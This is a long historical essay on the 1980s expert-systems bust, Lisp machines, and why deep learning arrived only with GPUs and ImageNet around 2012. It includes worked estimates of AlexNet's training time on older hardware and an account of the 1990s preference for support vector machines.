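Lisp programs ran slowly on ordinary computers. In many languages the programmer declares in advance what type of value a variable will hold, such as a whole number. A Lisp variable can hold any type, so the computer has to check the type each time it uses a value. On ordinary computers, these checks could make a simple addition take five times as long.

In 1973 Richard Greenblatt and Thomas Knight at MIT began to design the Lisp machine, a computer that checked data types in hardware. It attached a tag to each value, a few extra bits that recorded the value's type. The Symbolics 3600, a leading commercial model, used 36-bit words instead of the usual 32 to make room for the tags. It checked the tags of two values while adding them. If both were ordinary numbers, as they nearly always were, the check took no extra time. If not, the machine discarded the result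 and used a slower procedure. Lisp machines also had hardware support for garbage collection, which reclaims memory that a program no longer needs.

Besides speed, Lisp machines offered programmers a computer of their own instead of a large one shared with the rest of the laboratory, room in memory for large programs, and excellent programming tools. Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Incorporated, grew out of the MIT project, and Xerox and Texas Instruments also entered the market. Early models cost $50,000 to $70,000. By 1988 there were perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines in the world.

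Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations, and Senator attributes their victory over the Lisp machine makers to their much larger customer bases. Designing a processor costs roughly the same however many a company sells. A hypothetical $35 million design would add $5,000 to the price of each machine if the company sold 7,000, but $350 if it sold 100,000. The firm with more customers can therefore afford to redesign its processors more often. If ordinary processors double in speed every two years, a fivefold advantage disappears in less than five years unless the specialised manufacturer keeps up. By the end of the boom, cheap desktop computers could run Lisp faster than the machines built for it. Symbolics had started to put its processor on boards that fitted inside Sun and Apple computers, and Lisp Machines Incorporated went bankrupt.

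Expert systems needed Lisp machines less than marketers suggested. XCON ran on DEC's own general-purpose computers. After DEC moved it to a slower model in 1980, the slower hardware and extra features brought its average time per order to 15 minutes. DEC wanted less than two. John McDermott reports that the solution was to rewrite the inference engine in a lower-level language, which tests indicated would cut the time to about a minute and a half on the same computer.

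### A worst case, five years early

At the 1984 AAAI conference, Drew McDermott of Yale, who had no part in XCON, introduced a panel on the danger of excessive expectations. The transcript appeared as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). McDermott imagined what might go wrong within five years, though he thought even a milder version unlikely. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the disaster was happening just as McDermott had described, which slightly overstates the match.

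McDermott's scenario began with the collapse of Strategic Computing "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". DARPA abandoned its vehicle at the end of 1987, sooner than he had imagined. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom Haigh quotes, write that the agency's leaders chose "to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to high-performance numerical computing. But the program's work on speech recognition had gone well, and the robot vehicle research that DARPA funded at Carnegie Mellon laid the foundation for later successes.

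McDermott also imagined that the Fifth Generation would fail and that Japan's government would leave computing at once. The project did not give Japan the lead that Feigenbaum had warned about, but the government kept it running until 1992, as planned.

He predicted that every start-up would fail. Investors did stop funding new ones, and sales slumped, but three of the leading software firms lasted until at least the late 1990s. Carnegie Group survived until a British company bought it in 1998, and Inference Corporation survived until 1999. IntelliCorp moved its product to personal computers and did not sell its assets until 2019.

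McDermott expected large corporations to lose interest, and another panellist, Roger Schank, described how they might. Schank had noticed that many corporate AI groups consisted of people who had read a book about AI but had little training in it. He predicted that when these groups produced less than their employers expected, company presidents would complain to senior defence officials. Corporate groups did lose money and prestige, though DEC was still maintaining its systems in 1989.

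The scenario ended with a backlash so severe that nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and everybody renamed their projects. Renaming did become common. Companies that had sold rule-based programs as expert systems sold the same basic idea in the 1990s as "business logic", and academics wrote proposals about "decision support" or "optimization". But funding did not stop completely. Universities mostly kept their AI courses and staff, and in 1991 the main American computing societies recommended that all computer science students study AI.

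### What ended the boom

Within a few years, three separate problems damaged the field in different ways: expert systems were expensive to maintain, cheap workstations destroyed the market for Lisp machines, and DARPA cut its spending.

The difficulty of maintaining expert systems best explains their decline. Haigh argues that most companies could not develop the skills to use the software. They had bought it to automate expertise and found that they had to hire experts to maintain it, at a time when a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. The boom made the shortage worse. Schank told the 1984 panel that a DARPA official had complained to him of having more research money than researchers.

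Many projects never got as far as maintenance. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes its system as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation. That may have been an underestimate, since Senator counts 30 papers at a 1989 conference that accepted only systems in actual use. Still, 30 is not many for an industry that had been attracting around $1 billion a year.

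Some of the difficulty came from the method. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, note that the rules often did not specify the limits of the knowledge they contained, so a system could give an unreliable answer to an unusual case without warning. Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried to solve this by also writing down everyday knowledge, which he estimated would take 2,000 person-years. The project did not achieve what he had envisioned, partly because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible.

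The obvious alternative was for programs to learn from examples, but in 1981 John McDermott had already blamed the tangle of rules in XCON partly on "our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn". The collapse of expert systems therefore supports the missing-ideas explanation, as the collapse of perceptron research did in the 1960s.

Cheaper computers ruined the companies that made Lisp machines but should have helped expert systems, because customers could run the same shells on a workstation or a personal computer for much less. Demand for expert systems fell anyway. Strategic Computing's assumption about hardware was also wrong for hand-written rules, which did not recover as computers kept getting faster. The assumption may have been less wrong for vision, because the computers of 1990 were still very slow by later standards, and the result there might have been different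 if faster hardware had arrived earlier.

The government cuts came too late to have started the decline. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, more than a year before DARPA gave up its vehicle. The cuts also resulted partly from disappointing projects and partly from general pressure on the federal budget. They probably mattered most to universities and to the makers of Lisp machines, whose main customers were research laboratories.

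Haigh's comparison with relational databases helps separate these causes from hype. In the 1970s, many people doubted that relational databases, which store information in linked tables, were practical. As with expert systems, laboratories built impressive prototypes, start-ups with close ties to universities sold the software, and Turing Awards, computing's highest honour, followed. Yet the database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

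Databases and expert-system shells were both sold empty. A company could fill a database with records it already kept, but to use a shell it had to extract knowledge that its specialists had often never put into words, then keep that knowledge up to date. Senator identifies this work as the main cost of an expert system and the reason that shells were a poor business, since customers wanted programs that already contained the knowledge for their industry. Oracle and other database companies eventually added rule processing to their products.

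The comparison is imperfect because expert systems had Feigenbaum's campaign and a lot of public money behind them, which may have raised expectations higher than they were for databases. Still, a bold idea and a rush of start-ups were not enough to cause a crash.

### Do technologies follow a hype cycle?

The research firm Gartner popularised a model in which a new technology goes through five stages. A breakthrough attracts attention, and expectations rise to a peak, then fall into a "trough of disillusionment". People then work out what the technology is good for, and it settles into productive use. The model resembles the economist Hyman Minsky's account of financial bubbles, except that Minsky's ends in panic rather than recovery.

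Expert systems fit the first half well. Whether they recovered depends on what one counts. In Google's Ngram Viewer, the phrase "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, then fell even faster and did not recover. But companies still use rules to automate decisions. According to *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, programs that do XCON's job moved from rules to more general models of products and then into mainstream business software. Someone who counted installed systems under any name could reasonably say the technology had reached the final stage.

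A model that is consistent with both answers is hard to refute. Senator proposes instead that a boom can end in disillusionment, in a gentle decline to realistic use, or in the transformation that its supporters promised. This is more realistic because it allows a technology to avoid the trough, but it does not predict which outcome will occur.

A proper test of the hype cycle would start from a list of technologies that people were excited about at the time, including those since forgotten. Otherwise the sample would consist mostly of survivors, which makes recovery look normal. The test would also measure expectations and actual use separately, and fix in advance how deep a fall counts as a trough. One pair of cases is not conclusive, but relational databases show that a technology can go from a disputed idea to a universal product without a comparable collapse. A more basic problem with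 using the cycle to explain the timing of paradigm shifts is that it describes one technology falling and recovering, whereas AI research recovered with different methods.

### Fewer grants, more approaches

Busts are usually thought to deprive research of funding. Senator shares this view and tells AI researchers to be careful about their claims, because the failure of expert systems cut research funding as well as commercial investment. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh agrees that grants became harder to get, which left fewer opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Conference attendance reached its lowest point only in about 1999. But Haigh also argues that the loss of faith in the dominant approach made room for others.

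There is good evidence that the field became more varied. In the 1980s most AI researchers went to one of two general conferences. By the early 2010s, when total attendance had recovered, they were spread across about a dozen, on subjects such as robots and computer vision. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, rejected the elaborate internal models of earlier robots and built machines that reacted directly to their surroundings. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which quickly became the standard, emphasized probability and, unlike earlier textbooks, had a chapter on neural networks.

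It is less clear that the bust caused this. In the mid-1980s, when expert systems were at their height, Judea Pearl of the University of California developed Bayesian networks, which represent uncertain beliefs and update them as evidence arrives. IBM had begun its statistical work on speech in the 1970s. Its researchers trained their system on large amounts of text, including 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed for its defence against antitrust actions. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed all night to process one sentence. IBM did not regard this work as AI or depend on AI grants for it.

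Statistical methods became mainstream in language research by about 1992, as processors and memory became cheap enough to run them without a mainframe. Falling hardware prices explain the date at least as well as the bust does. The bust may also have reduced institutional inertia by making researchers more willing to consider these methods, but that effect is hard to measure. South Korea offers a possible comparison, because Haigh notes that AI funding and publications there rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. If Korean researchers adopted statistical methods just as quickly without a winter, the bust was not necessary for the shift.

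Neural networks gained less from the new openness than one might expect. Interest revived in the mid-1990s, but they remained marginal until the 2010s. Many neural network researchers avoided the AI label, which the winter had discredited, and felt out of place in AI societies where symbolic methods still dominated. They had started their own conference in 1987. According to Communications of the ACM, Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, found that few of the machine learning specialists he invited to join its programme committee were interested.

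## From backpropagation to AlexNet, 1986–2012: hardware, data and software

In 1986 neural network researchers gained a well-known procedure for training hidden units, which Widrow and Rosenblatt had lacked. Most AI researchers took another 26 years to accept it. Hooker argues that the delay occurred because the computers of the time were the wrong kind for neural networks. Readers can check part of this claim with simple arithmetic, using the published details of AlexNet's training.

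### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that specialised chips were a poor investment between 1980 and 2010, because general-purpose processors became about a thousand times faster and each new generation sped up every existing program. A specialised chip could soon lose its advantage, as Lisp machines did. Developing a new chip now costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years. Manufacturers therefore kept to general-purpose designs. Machine learning researchers had no influence over those designs, so they treated hardware as fixed and looked for algorithms that ran well on it.

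Without suitable hardware, a good idea can look like a bad one. Hooker's early example is Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough to build it. Engineers rediscovered the principles of his design a century later, when they had the electronics to make them work.

Hooker argues that neural networks had the same problem, because ordinary processors were bad at parallel arithmetic. Engineers built chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but the market was too small to pay for improved versions. The approach was rescued by GPUs, which video game players had paid to develop and which by chance suited neural networks as well.

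This argument claims both that unsuitable hardware delayed neural networks and that ideas succeed because they suit the hardware, not because they are better. The second claim gives the lottery its name, and it needs different evidence from the first. Even if a lack of suitable hardware delayed neural networks, they could still have succeeded because they were better.

Hooker's dates also make the delay look longer than it was. She writes that researchers invented backpropagation in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. The last two dates belong to a journal version of Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis and a reprint of the well-known 1986 paper. Her 1963 reference appears to be an article by Karl Steinbuch and U. A. W. Piske on the "learning matrix", a device that stored associations in a single grid of connections and had no hidden layers to train. Hooker counts four decades from the first paper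 on backpropagation to the first useful parallel hardware in the early 2000s. The delay is a little over three decades if counted from Linnainmaa's thesis and less than two if counted from 1986.

### Matrices and memory

Nearly all the arithmetic in training a neural network is matrix multiplication. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, the million weights form a table, or matrix, *W*, with one row for each unit, and the inputs form a column of numbers, *x*. Each unit multiplies every input by the matching weight in its row and adds up the results, so the product *Wx* gives the totals for all 1,000 units.

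The backward pass needs two more products. Let δ be the column of error signals, one for each unit. Multiplying δ by *W* with its rows and columns swapped sends the error back to the previous layer. Multiplying δ by *x* written as a row gives the adjustment for every weight. Each of the three products takes two operations per weight, so the total is about six per weight for each example.

An ordinary computer's central processing unit (CPU) keeps most of its data in a separate memory and fetches it through a single channel, which engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck. A weight usually takes up four bytes, and the forward pass uses it for only two operations per example. If the memory delivers 4 billion bytes per second, the CPU receives a billion weights each second and can do at most 2 billion operations per second, however fast its arithmetic is.

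The cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, avoids the problem if the network fits inside it. The Pentium 4 processor that Steinkraus, Buck and Simard used in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005) had a 512-kilobyte cache, enough for about 130,000 weights, whereas AlexNet had 60 million.

A GPU draws a picture by running the same short program for every pixel. Because each pixel can be computed independently, the chip can use hundreds of simple processors at once, and it has much higher memory bandwidth than a CPU to keep them supplied with data. The entries of a matrix product can also be computed independently, so the same design suits matrix multiplication.

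Programmers can also relieve the bottleneck by grouping examples into batches. If a matrix *X* holds 100 examples side by side, a processor computing *WX* can use each weight 100 times each time it fetches it. This helps CPUs as well as GPUs, which is one reason to doubt Hooker's statement that training networks with several layers on CPUs "simply wasn't possible". LeCun's cheque reader had several layers, and he trained it on ordinary computers. The bottleneck limited how large a network it was practical to train.

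### AlexNet on older computers

Because a convolutional network reuses its detectors across the image, AlexNet's 60 million weights take part in about 720 million multiplications per image. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained it on 1.2 million images and went through the whole set about 90 times. At six operations for each multiplication in the forward pass, the total is

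720 million × 6 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Dividing this by the speed a computer reaches when it trains a network gives the training time. That speed is usually far below the manufacturer's figure.

The Pentium 4 that Steinkraus and colleagues used is a reasonable reference point for 2006. It trained a network of 794,000 weights on 89 examples per second, or about 0.4 billion operations per second. It ran 2.2 times faster with Intel's optimised mathematics library.

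*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) allows an indirect estimate of training speed in 1998. The researchers updated 5 billion weights per second on a GPU, which they put at 40 times the speed of a CPU of their own time. They considered the processors of more than a decade earlier at least 20 times slower still. This implies about 6 million weight updates per second in 1998, or some 40 million operations per second.

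For 1989, the estimate below uses 10 MIPS, which Moravec gives as the speed of the computers that ran text-reading programs in the late 1980s. It generously assumes that every instruction did a useful piece of arithmetic, so the true time could easily be ten times longer.

| Computer | Operations per second in training | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation, 1989 | at most 10 million | at least 1,500 years |
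| Workstation, 1998 | about 40 million | about 400 years |
| Pentium 4 PC, 2005–2006 | 0.4–0.9 billion | 16–35 years |
| The same PC with a graphics card | 1.4 billion | about 11 years |
| AlexNet's two GPUs, 2012 | about 1 trillion | 5–6 days |

The figure for 2006 is the most open to dispute. A Pentium 4 could in theory do 12 billion operations per second, and at that speed AlexNet would have taken about 15 months to train. No real program would have reached that speed, but a skilled programmer who used large batches might have cut the time to a few years, and several computers could have shared the work. These methods would not have been enough in 1989 or 1998. Designers also need many trial runs to choose a network's size and settings, so even a year of training per run would have made the project impractical.

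A few people did have fast enough machines. By 1997 ASCI Red, a supercomputer that the American government used to simulate nuclear weapons, could do a trillion operations per second, about as many as AlexNet's two graphics cards did in training. It could perhaps have trained AlexNet in a week or two. AI researchers had no access to anything like it, as Moravec told Hanson.

These figures strongly support Hooker's first claim for networks of AlexNet's size. They provide less evidence about smaller networks, which might have been enough to convince people that the approach worked.

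### Graphics cards, 2004–2011

The earliest GPU experiments had to express neural networks as graphics operations. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, stored inputs and weights as textures, the images that a graphics card wraps around three-dimensional objects. They then had the card draw a rectangle across the whole screen, so that the colour of each pixel was one entry of the matrix product. Their network searched pictures for text, one window of 11 by 11 pixels at a time, and ran about 20 times faster than on a CPU.

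Hooker lists Oh and Jung's paper among those in which researchers used GPUs to train networks, but Oh and Jung used the GPU only to speed up running a network they had already trained. Packing the data into textures took nearly 90% of the GPU's time.

Steinkraus and colleagues did train a network on a GPU a year later. High-end cards cost only $200 to $500, and the team hoped to shorten the training of handwriting recognisers, which took weeks. One of their two cards rounded numbers so coarsely that some of the many tiny corrections made during training were lost, and the network made about twice as many errors as one trained on a CPU. The other card was accurate and trained the largest network 3.3 times faster than a basic CPU program, but only 1.5 times faster than one using Intel's optimised library.

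The same work is rare direct evidence for Hooker's second claim. Steinkraus and colleagues considered several learning methods for the GPU and rejected decision trees, support vector machines and others because they needed too much access to memory. Support vector machines, which separate classes with the widest possible gap between them, were the main rivals of neural networks at the time. The GPU therefore favoured one method over another. But other programmers had support vector machines running well on GPUs by 2008, so this disadvantage cannot explain why support vector machines lost to neural networks in 2012.

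Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) adapted the approach to convolutional networks in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. They copied each image patch that a detector covers into its own column of a matrix, so that one matrix multiplication could apply all the detectors at every position. A detector of 5 by 5 pixels fits into an image of 28 by 28 pixels in 576 positions, so the image becomes a matrix of 25 rows and 576 columns. This stores most pixels many times over, but it allows the program to use fast, ready-made multiplication routines. Most of the gain came from better software, since the change made training 2.4 to 3 times faster on a CPU, and a GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than the original program.

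GPUs became much easier to use in 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language similar to C that let programmers write calculations without expressing them as graphics operations. Two years later, in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported training up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core CPU (55 times in another version of the abstract). They cut the training time of a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. AlexNet had fewer weights but needed far more arithmetic per weight.

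Raina and colleagues trained their network one layer at a time on unlabelled data. Many researchers thought deep networks needed some preparation of this kind, because those that started from random weights seemed to learn no better than shallow ones. In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues asked whether randomly initialized deep networks simply needed more training.

They used MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Their best network had five hidden layers, 12 million weights and no special design. The program stretched, rotated and distorted the training digits before each pass, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. After 114.5 hours of training on a graphics card, it got 35 of the test digits wrong, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous records, both from more complicated methods, were 0.39% and 0.40%.

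Cireşan and colleagues call this significantly better, but the difference is only four errors in 10,000. The more important result is that plain backpropagation worked on a deep network at all. At the speeds they report, the full experiment would have taken about six months on a CPU in 2010 and ten years in 1998.

A weaker result would have been possible much earlier. Their networks reached an error rate below 1%, good by the standards of 1998, in less than two hours. That would have taken roughly two months on a 1998 processor, so a patient researcher with one workstation could have shown in the late 1990s that deep networks were trainable. Slow hardware made this experiment unattractive, and the widespread belief that it would fail must have discouraged people too.

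The group then moved on to convolutional networks. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues achieved the best published error rates on two sets of small object images, 2.53% on NORB and 19.51% on CIFAR-10. Hooker cites a 2011 paper from this group as the start of a jump in performance on ImageNet, but the abstract of *High-Performance Neural Networks* mentions no ImageNet result, and AlexNet was the first neural network to enter the ImageNet contest. A combination of the group's networks also won a traffic-sign contest in 2011. The organisers measured human error at 1.19%, and Schmidhuber writes in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) that his team's system did twice as well as people and six times as well as the best method without neural networks.

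The reported speed-ups depend heavily on how well programmers had tuned the CPU version, so the rise from 3 to 70 exaggerates how much the chips improved. Still, researchers had adequate hardware for perhaps four years before the shift and an easy way to program it for five, a small part of the 26 years from 1986 to 2012. The card that Cireşan and colleagues used in 2010 had been on sale since 2008. At the rate they achieved, training AlexNet on it would have taken about six months, and more efficient code could probably have reduced that to weeks.

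### Sixteen thousand cores or twelve GPUs

Companies with enough money could also use very many CPUs. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections at Google on 10 million unlabelled images from the internet. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The network became famous because one of its units learned to respond to cats.

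Hooker writes that a year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. That team's paper, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates et al., 2013), reports training a network of a billion weights in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. Hooker's figures seem to describe only one of those machines. The correction hardly weakens her point, since twelve gaming graphics cards still replaced a computing cluster that no university department could have afforded.

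The Google project also shows that by 2012 anyone with a data centre could train large networks. GPUs mattered because they made this affordable for small academic groups such as Hinton's at the University of Toronto.

### How AlexNet worked

AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every unit took input from the whole previous layer. The last layer gave a probability for each of 1,000 categories. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics card, so Krizhevsky and colleagues divided it between two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers.

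They took several measures against overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. The program cut random squares of 224 by 224 pixels from each 256 by 256 image, sometimes mirrored them, and slightly varied their colours. In two of the last layers, it switched off a random half of the units for each training example, so that no unit could rely on particular others. This technique, called dropout, roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted badly.

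The contest counted an answer as wrong only if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. By this measure, a single AlexNet had an error rate of about 18%. Averaging the predictions of five such networks gave the 16.4% that usually appears in histories. Adding two networks that had first trained on a larger part of ImageNet lowered the error to 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. No single trick can account for a gap that large. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results further.

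### Labelled images

ImageNet was as new as the hardware. Its builders took photographs from the web and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to sort them into about 20,000 categories. The annual contest, which used 1,000 of the categories, began in 2010. Hwang (2018) points out in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that teams using traditional methods did not get their error rate below 25% in the first two years.

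Hwang argues that even if the data had existed earlier, neural networks could not have reached this level without more computing power. The training times above support this for the 1990s. But computing power would not have been enough without the data either. Without ImageNet or a similar dataset, AlexNet's two graphics cards could have trained a network of 60 million weights, but one that mostly memorised its examples.

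Neural networks could win contests without large datasets. Cireşan and colleagues used a GPU to get the best result on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. With handwriting, computing power could partly replace data, because distorting an image of a 7 produces a plausible new example of a 7. Photographs offer less scope for this, because shifting or mirroring a picture of a dog does not produce a different breed in a different pose.

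ImageNet's main contribution may have been to make the difference between old and new methods large enough to notice. The old methods already read more than 99% of MNIST digits correctly, so a much better method could gain only a few tenths of a percentage point there. They still failed on a quarter of the images in ImageNet.

GPUs that could train AlexNet went on sale in 2008, and ImageNet was released in 2009. These dates are too close together to tell from the timing of the shift whether the hardware or the data was the last requirement to be met.

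### Activation functions, initial weights and dropout

The two missing ideas on Hinton's list, a better function inside each unit and better initial weights, both affect the error signal as it travels back through the network. Each layer multiplies the signal by its weights and by the slope of its units' function. Many early networks used an S-shaped function whose slope is at most 1/4. If the weights are around 1, a signal following a single path back through five layers shrinks to less than a thousandth of its original size (1/4⁵ = 1/1,024), so the early layers learn almost nothing.

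The simpler function in AlexNet, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), has a slope of 1 for every positive input. In a test on CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a small network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than one with an S-shaped function. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about six, because the network with ReLUs needed about a sixth of the computation to reach the same performance. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At that rate, waiting two and a half to four years for cheaper hardware would have given the same gain.

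The initial weights mattered, but a simple method was enough to set them. In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues chose them at random between −0.05 and 0.05, kept an S-shaped activation function with a steeper slope, and successfully trained networks with five hidden layers. AlexNet's designers also started with small random weights. Neither group needed to train one layer at a time, the method that had revived interest in deep networks after 2006.

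Mistaken theories may have been a bigger obstacle than missing techniques. Leech and colleagues list several that were common among researchers: training would get stuck in poor solutions, the error signal would always vanish, and a network with so many weights was bound to overfit. The last belief came from a misuse of statistical theory. It kept researchers working with small models, which gave them little reason to ask for faster computers.

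Leech and colleagues also describe an attempt to measure how much new knowledge the breakthrough needed. Two researchers started from the best practices of 2011 and wrote a complete recipe for an ImageNet network with 95% accuracy. The recipe took 1,032 bits, about as much information as 129 characters of text. The essential additions were three techniques for keeping training stable in very deep networks, all of which became standard only after AlexNet. Little had to be added, but the recipe's length doesn't measure how hard the additions were to find, because a short instruction can take years of experiments to discover.

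### Software

Hooker extends her argument to programming languages. Lisp and Prolog were well suited to expressing logical rules, and AI students had to learn at least one of them. Writing neural networks in them was cumbersome, so most neural network researchers used lower-level languages such as C++. In her account, these researchers had no convenient language until Matlab in 1992, and better tools came only in 2002, with Lush and Torch.

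Lush is an awkward example because it is a dialect of Lisp. LeCun and Léon Bottou developed it from a neural network simulator they had written in the late 1980s. A determined group could build its own tools, even in an unsuitable language. Other groups could not repeat the work without rewriting all the software, and this probably slowed the spread of neural networks more than their development.

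The history of GPU software supports the same conclusion. The developers of *Caffe*, a free deep learning program released by Berkeley's BAIR lab after AlexNet, turned convolution into matrix multiplication and then found that Chellapilla and his colleagues had done the same in 2006. The trick had gone unnoticed for years because no widely used program contained it. Krizhevsky wrote his own GPU code for AlexNet, so the convenient libraries that came later cannot explain its result in 2012. They do help explain why nearly every contest entry used deep learning in 2014.

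### A 1990s laboratory with unlimited compute

A laboratory with unlimited computing power in 1998 would already have had backpropagation and convolutional networks, and would not have needed GPUs or their software. It could have done without ReLUs, since a sixfold increase in training time would not have mattered, and it could have found good initial weights by trying thousands of settings.

Before dropout was known, researchers could reduce overfitting by averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks. Dropout is attractive mainly because it gives a similar benefit with a small fraction of the computation. Most of the new ideas in AlexNet saved computation or made better use of it, so it is misleading to treat ideas and hardware as fully separate explanations.

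The laboratory would still have lacked the photographs. Labelling them would have been feasible. If three people had each spent ten seconds on each of 1.2 million images, the work would have taken 10,000 hours in total, or about five years for one person. Finding the images would have been harder. Digital cameras were rare in 1998 and the web was small, so the laboratory would have had to collect and scan photographs on a scale that nobody in computer vision had attempted. Its researchers would also have had to believe that so much data was worth having, when the theory of the time suggested that a network large enough to use it would overfit.

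The laboratory could have matched the 2010 digit result with the data that existed. This probably would not have changed many minds, since the same result changed few in 2010.

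## How researchers resisted and adopted deep learning, 1995–2022

Slow computers explain why nobody trained a network like AlexNet in the 1990s, but not why so few researchers were working towards one. From the mid-1990s, most of the field preferred other statistical methods, above all the support vector machine (SVM). Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues developed it at Bell Labs, where LeCun had built his cheque reader. Whether this preference was institutional inertia depends on how good researchers' reasons for it were.

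### Support vector machines

An SVM sorts examples into two classes. Each example is a list of numbers, *x*, with a label *y* of +1 or −1. The program computes *w*·*x* + *b*, a weighted sum plus a constant, and takes its sign as the answer. A perceptron's output unit does much the same, but Rosenblatt's rule stops at any boundary that separates the training examples. An SVM looks for the boundary with the widest gap, or margin, between the classes. The width of the margin is 2/‖*w*‖, so training minimises

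½‖*w*‖² + *C* · Σ max(0, 1 − *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*)).

The first term favours small weights and therefore a wide margin. The second adds a penalty for every example that lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of it, and *C* sets how much these penalties count.

This expression is convex, meaning its graph is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Two laboratories with the same data and settings therefore get essentially the same classifier. A neural network's error has many valleys, so the result depends on the random initial weights, the step size and how long the researcher keeps training and adjusting the network. When a network did badly, a reviewer could not easily tell whether the method was wrong for the task or the researcher had chosen poor settings.

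SVMs could also solve XOR without hidden units. If "on" is +1 and "off" is −1, the product *x*₁*x*₂ is −1 when exactly one input is on and +1 otherwise, so a program given this product as an extra input needs only a simple threshold. An SVM gets such products from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. One such kernel, for examples *x* and *z*, is (1 + *x*₁*z*₁ + *x*₂*z*₂)², which includes the term 2*x*₁*x*₂*z*₁*z*₂ when multiplied out. Using this kernel has the same effect as adding the product to the inputs, and training remains convex.

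Vapnik's theory also guaranteed an upper limit on a method's error on new examples. This limit is the error on the training examples plus a term that grows with the method's flexibility. A wide margin keeps this term small however many inputs there are. For neural networks, the corresponding term grew with the number of weights, and for a network with more weights than examples the limit could exceed 100%. A limit above 100% gives no information about how the network will perform, but many researchers read it as a warning.

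The main drawback of SVMs was that kernels scaled badly, though this hardly mattered while most datasets were small. Training may need the similarity of every pair of examples, which is a million numbers for 1,000 examples but 1.44 trillion, or almost 6 terabytes, for the 1.2 million images that AlexNet used. Programmers found ways to avoid storing the whole table, and with very large datasets they usually used simple linear boundaries instead of kernels.

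### Features designed by hand

An SVM needs useful inputs, and raw pixels are poor ones. In lecture slides from MIT, LeCun (2013) describes the standard approach to object recognition between 2006 and 2012. A fixed program first summarised each small patch of the image, mostly by the directions of its edges. A second step grouped similar patches without labels. Only the classifier at the end learned from labelled examples.

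LeCun notes that the perceptron had the same structure, a trainable classifier on top of a fixed feature extractor, and he dismisses most practical machine learning as "glorified linear classifiers" or "glorified template matching". He was promoting the alternative, but the comparison fairly describes where the learning took place. He also notes that designing the features took experts considerable effort. A network that learned its own features could make that expertise worthless, so computer vision researchers had more to lose than people who worked mainly on classifiers.

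Neural networks displaced these methods at different times in different fields. In slides for a computer vision workshop, LeCun (2013) dates convolutional networks for handwriting to the late 1980s and deep networks for speech recognition to 2010. For object recognition, he lists hand-designed features with SVMs in 2005 and 2006, convolutional networks partly trained on unlabelled data in 2009 and 2010, and fully supervised ones only in 2012. Convolutional networks could detect faces by 1993, but a well-known method from 2001 used simple hand-designed features instead. Researchers could therefore reach quite different conclusions about neural networks depending on which field they watched.

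### Rejected papers

In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt complained that neural networks had fallen out of favour over the previous five years. Neural network researchers had founded the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS, now NeurIPS) in 1987, but Simard and his colleagues recalled its organisers remarking in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" or "Bayesian networks" were more likely to be.

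The correlation could come from biased reviewing, but it would also appear if the strongest researchers had already moved to other methods and the remaining papers were weaker. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing reviews of equally good papers.

Stories of rejected papers need similar caution, because most submissions are rejected. Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2003 Venue Overview* lists 717 submissions and 198 acceptances, a rejection rate of 72%. Its list of the most frequent authors includes Jason Weston, with five papers, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Olivier Bousquet, with four each. All three worked on SVMs and related methods, and people who publish regularly at a conference also tend to review for it.

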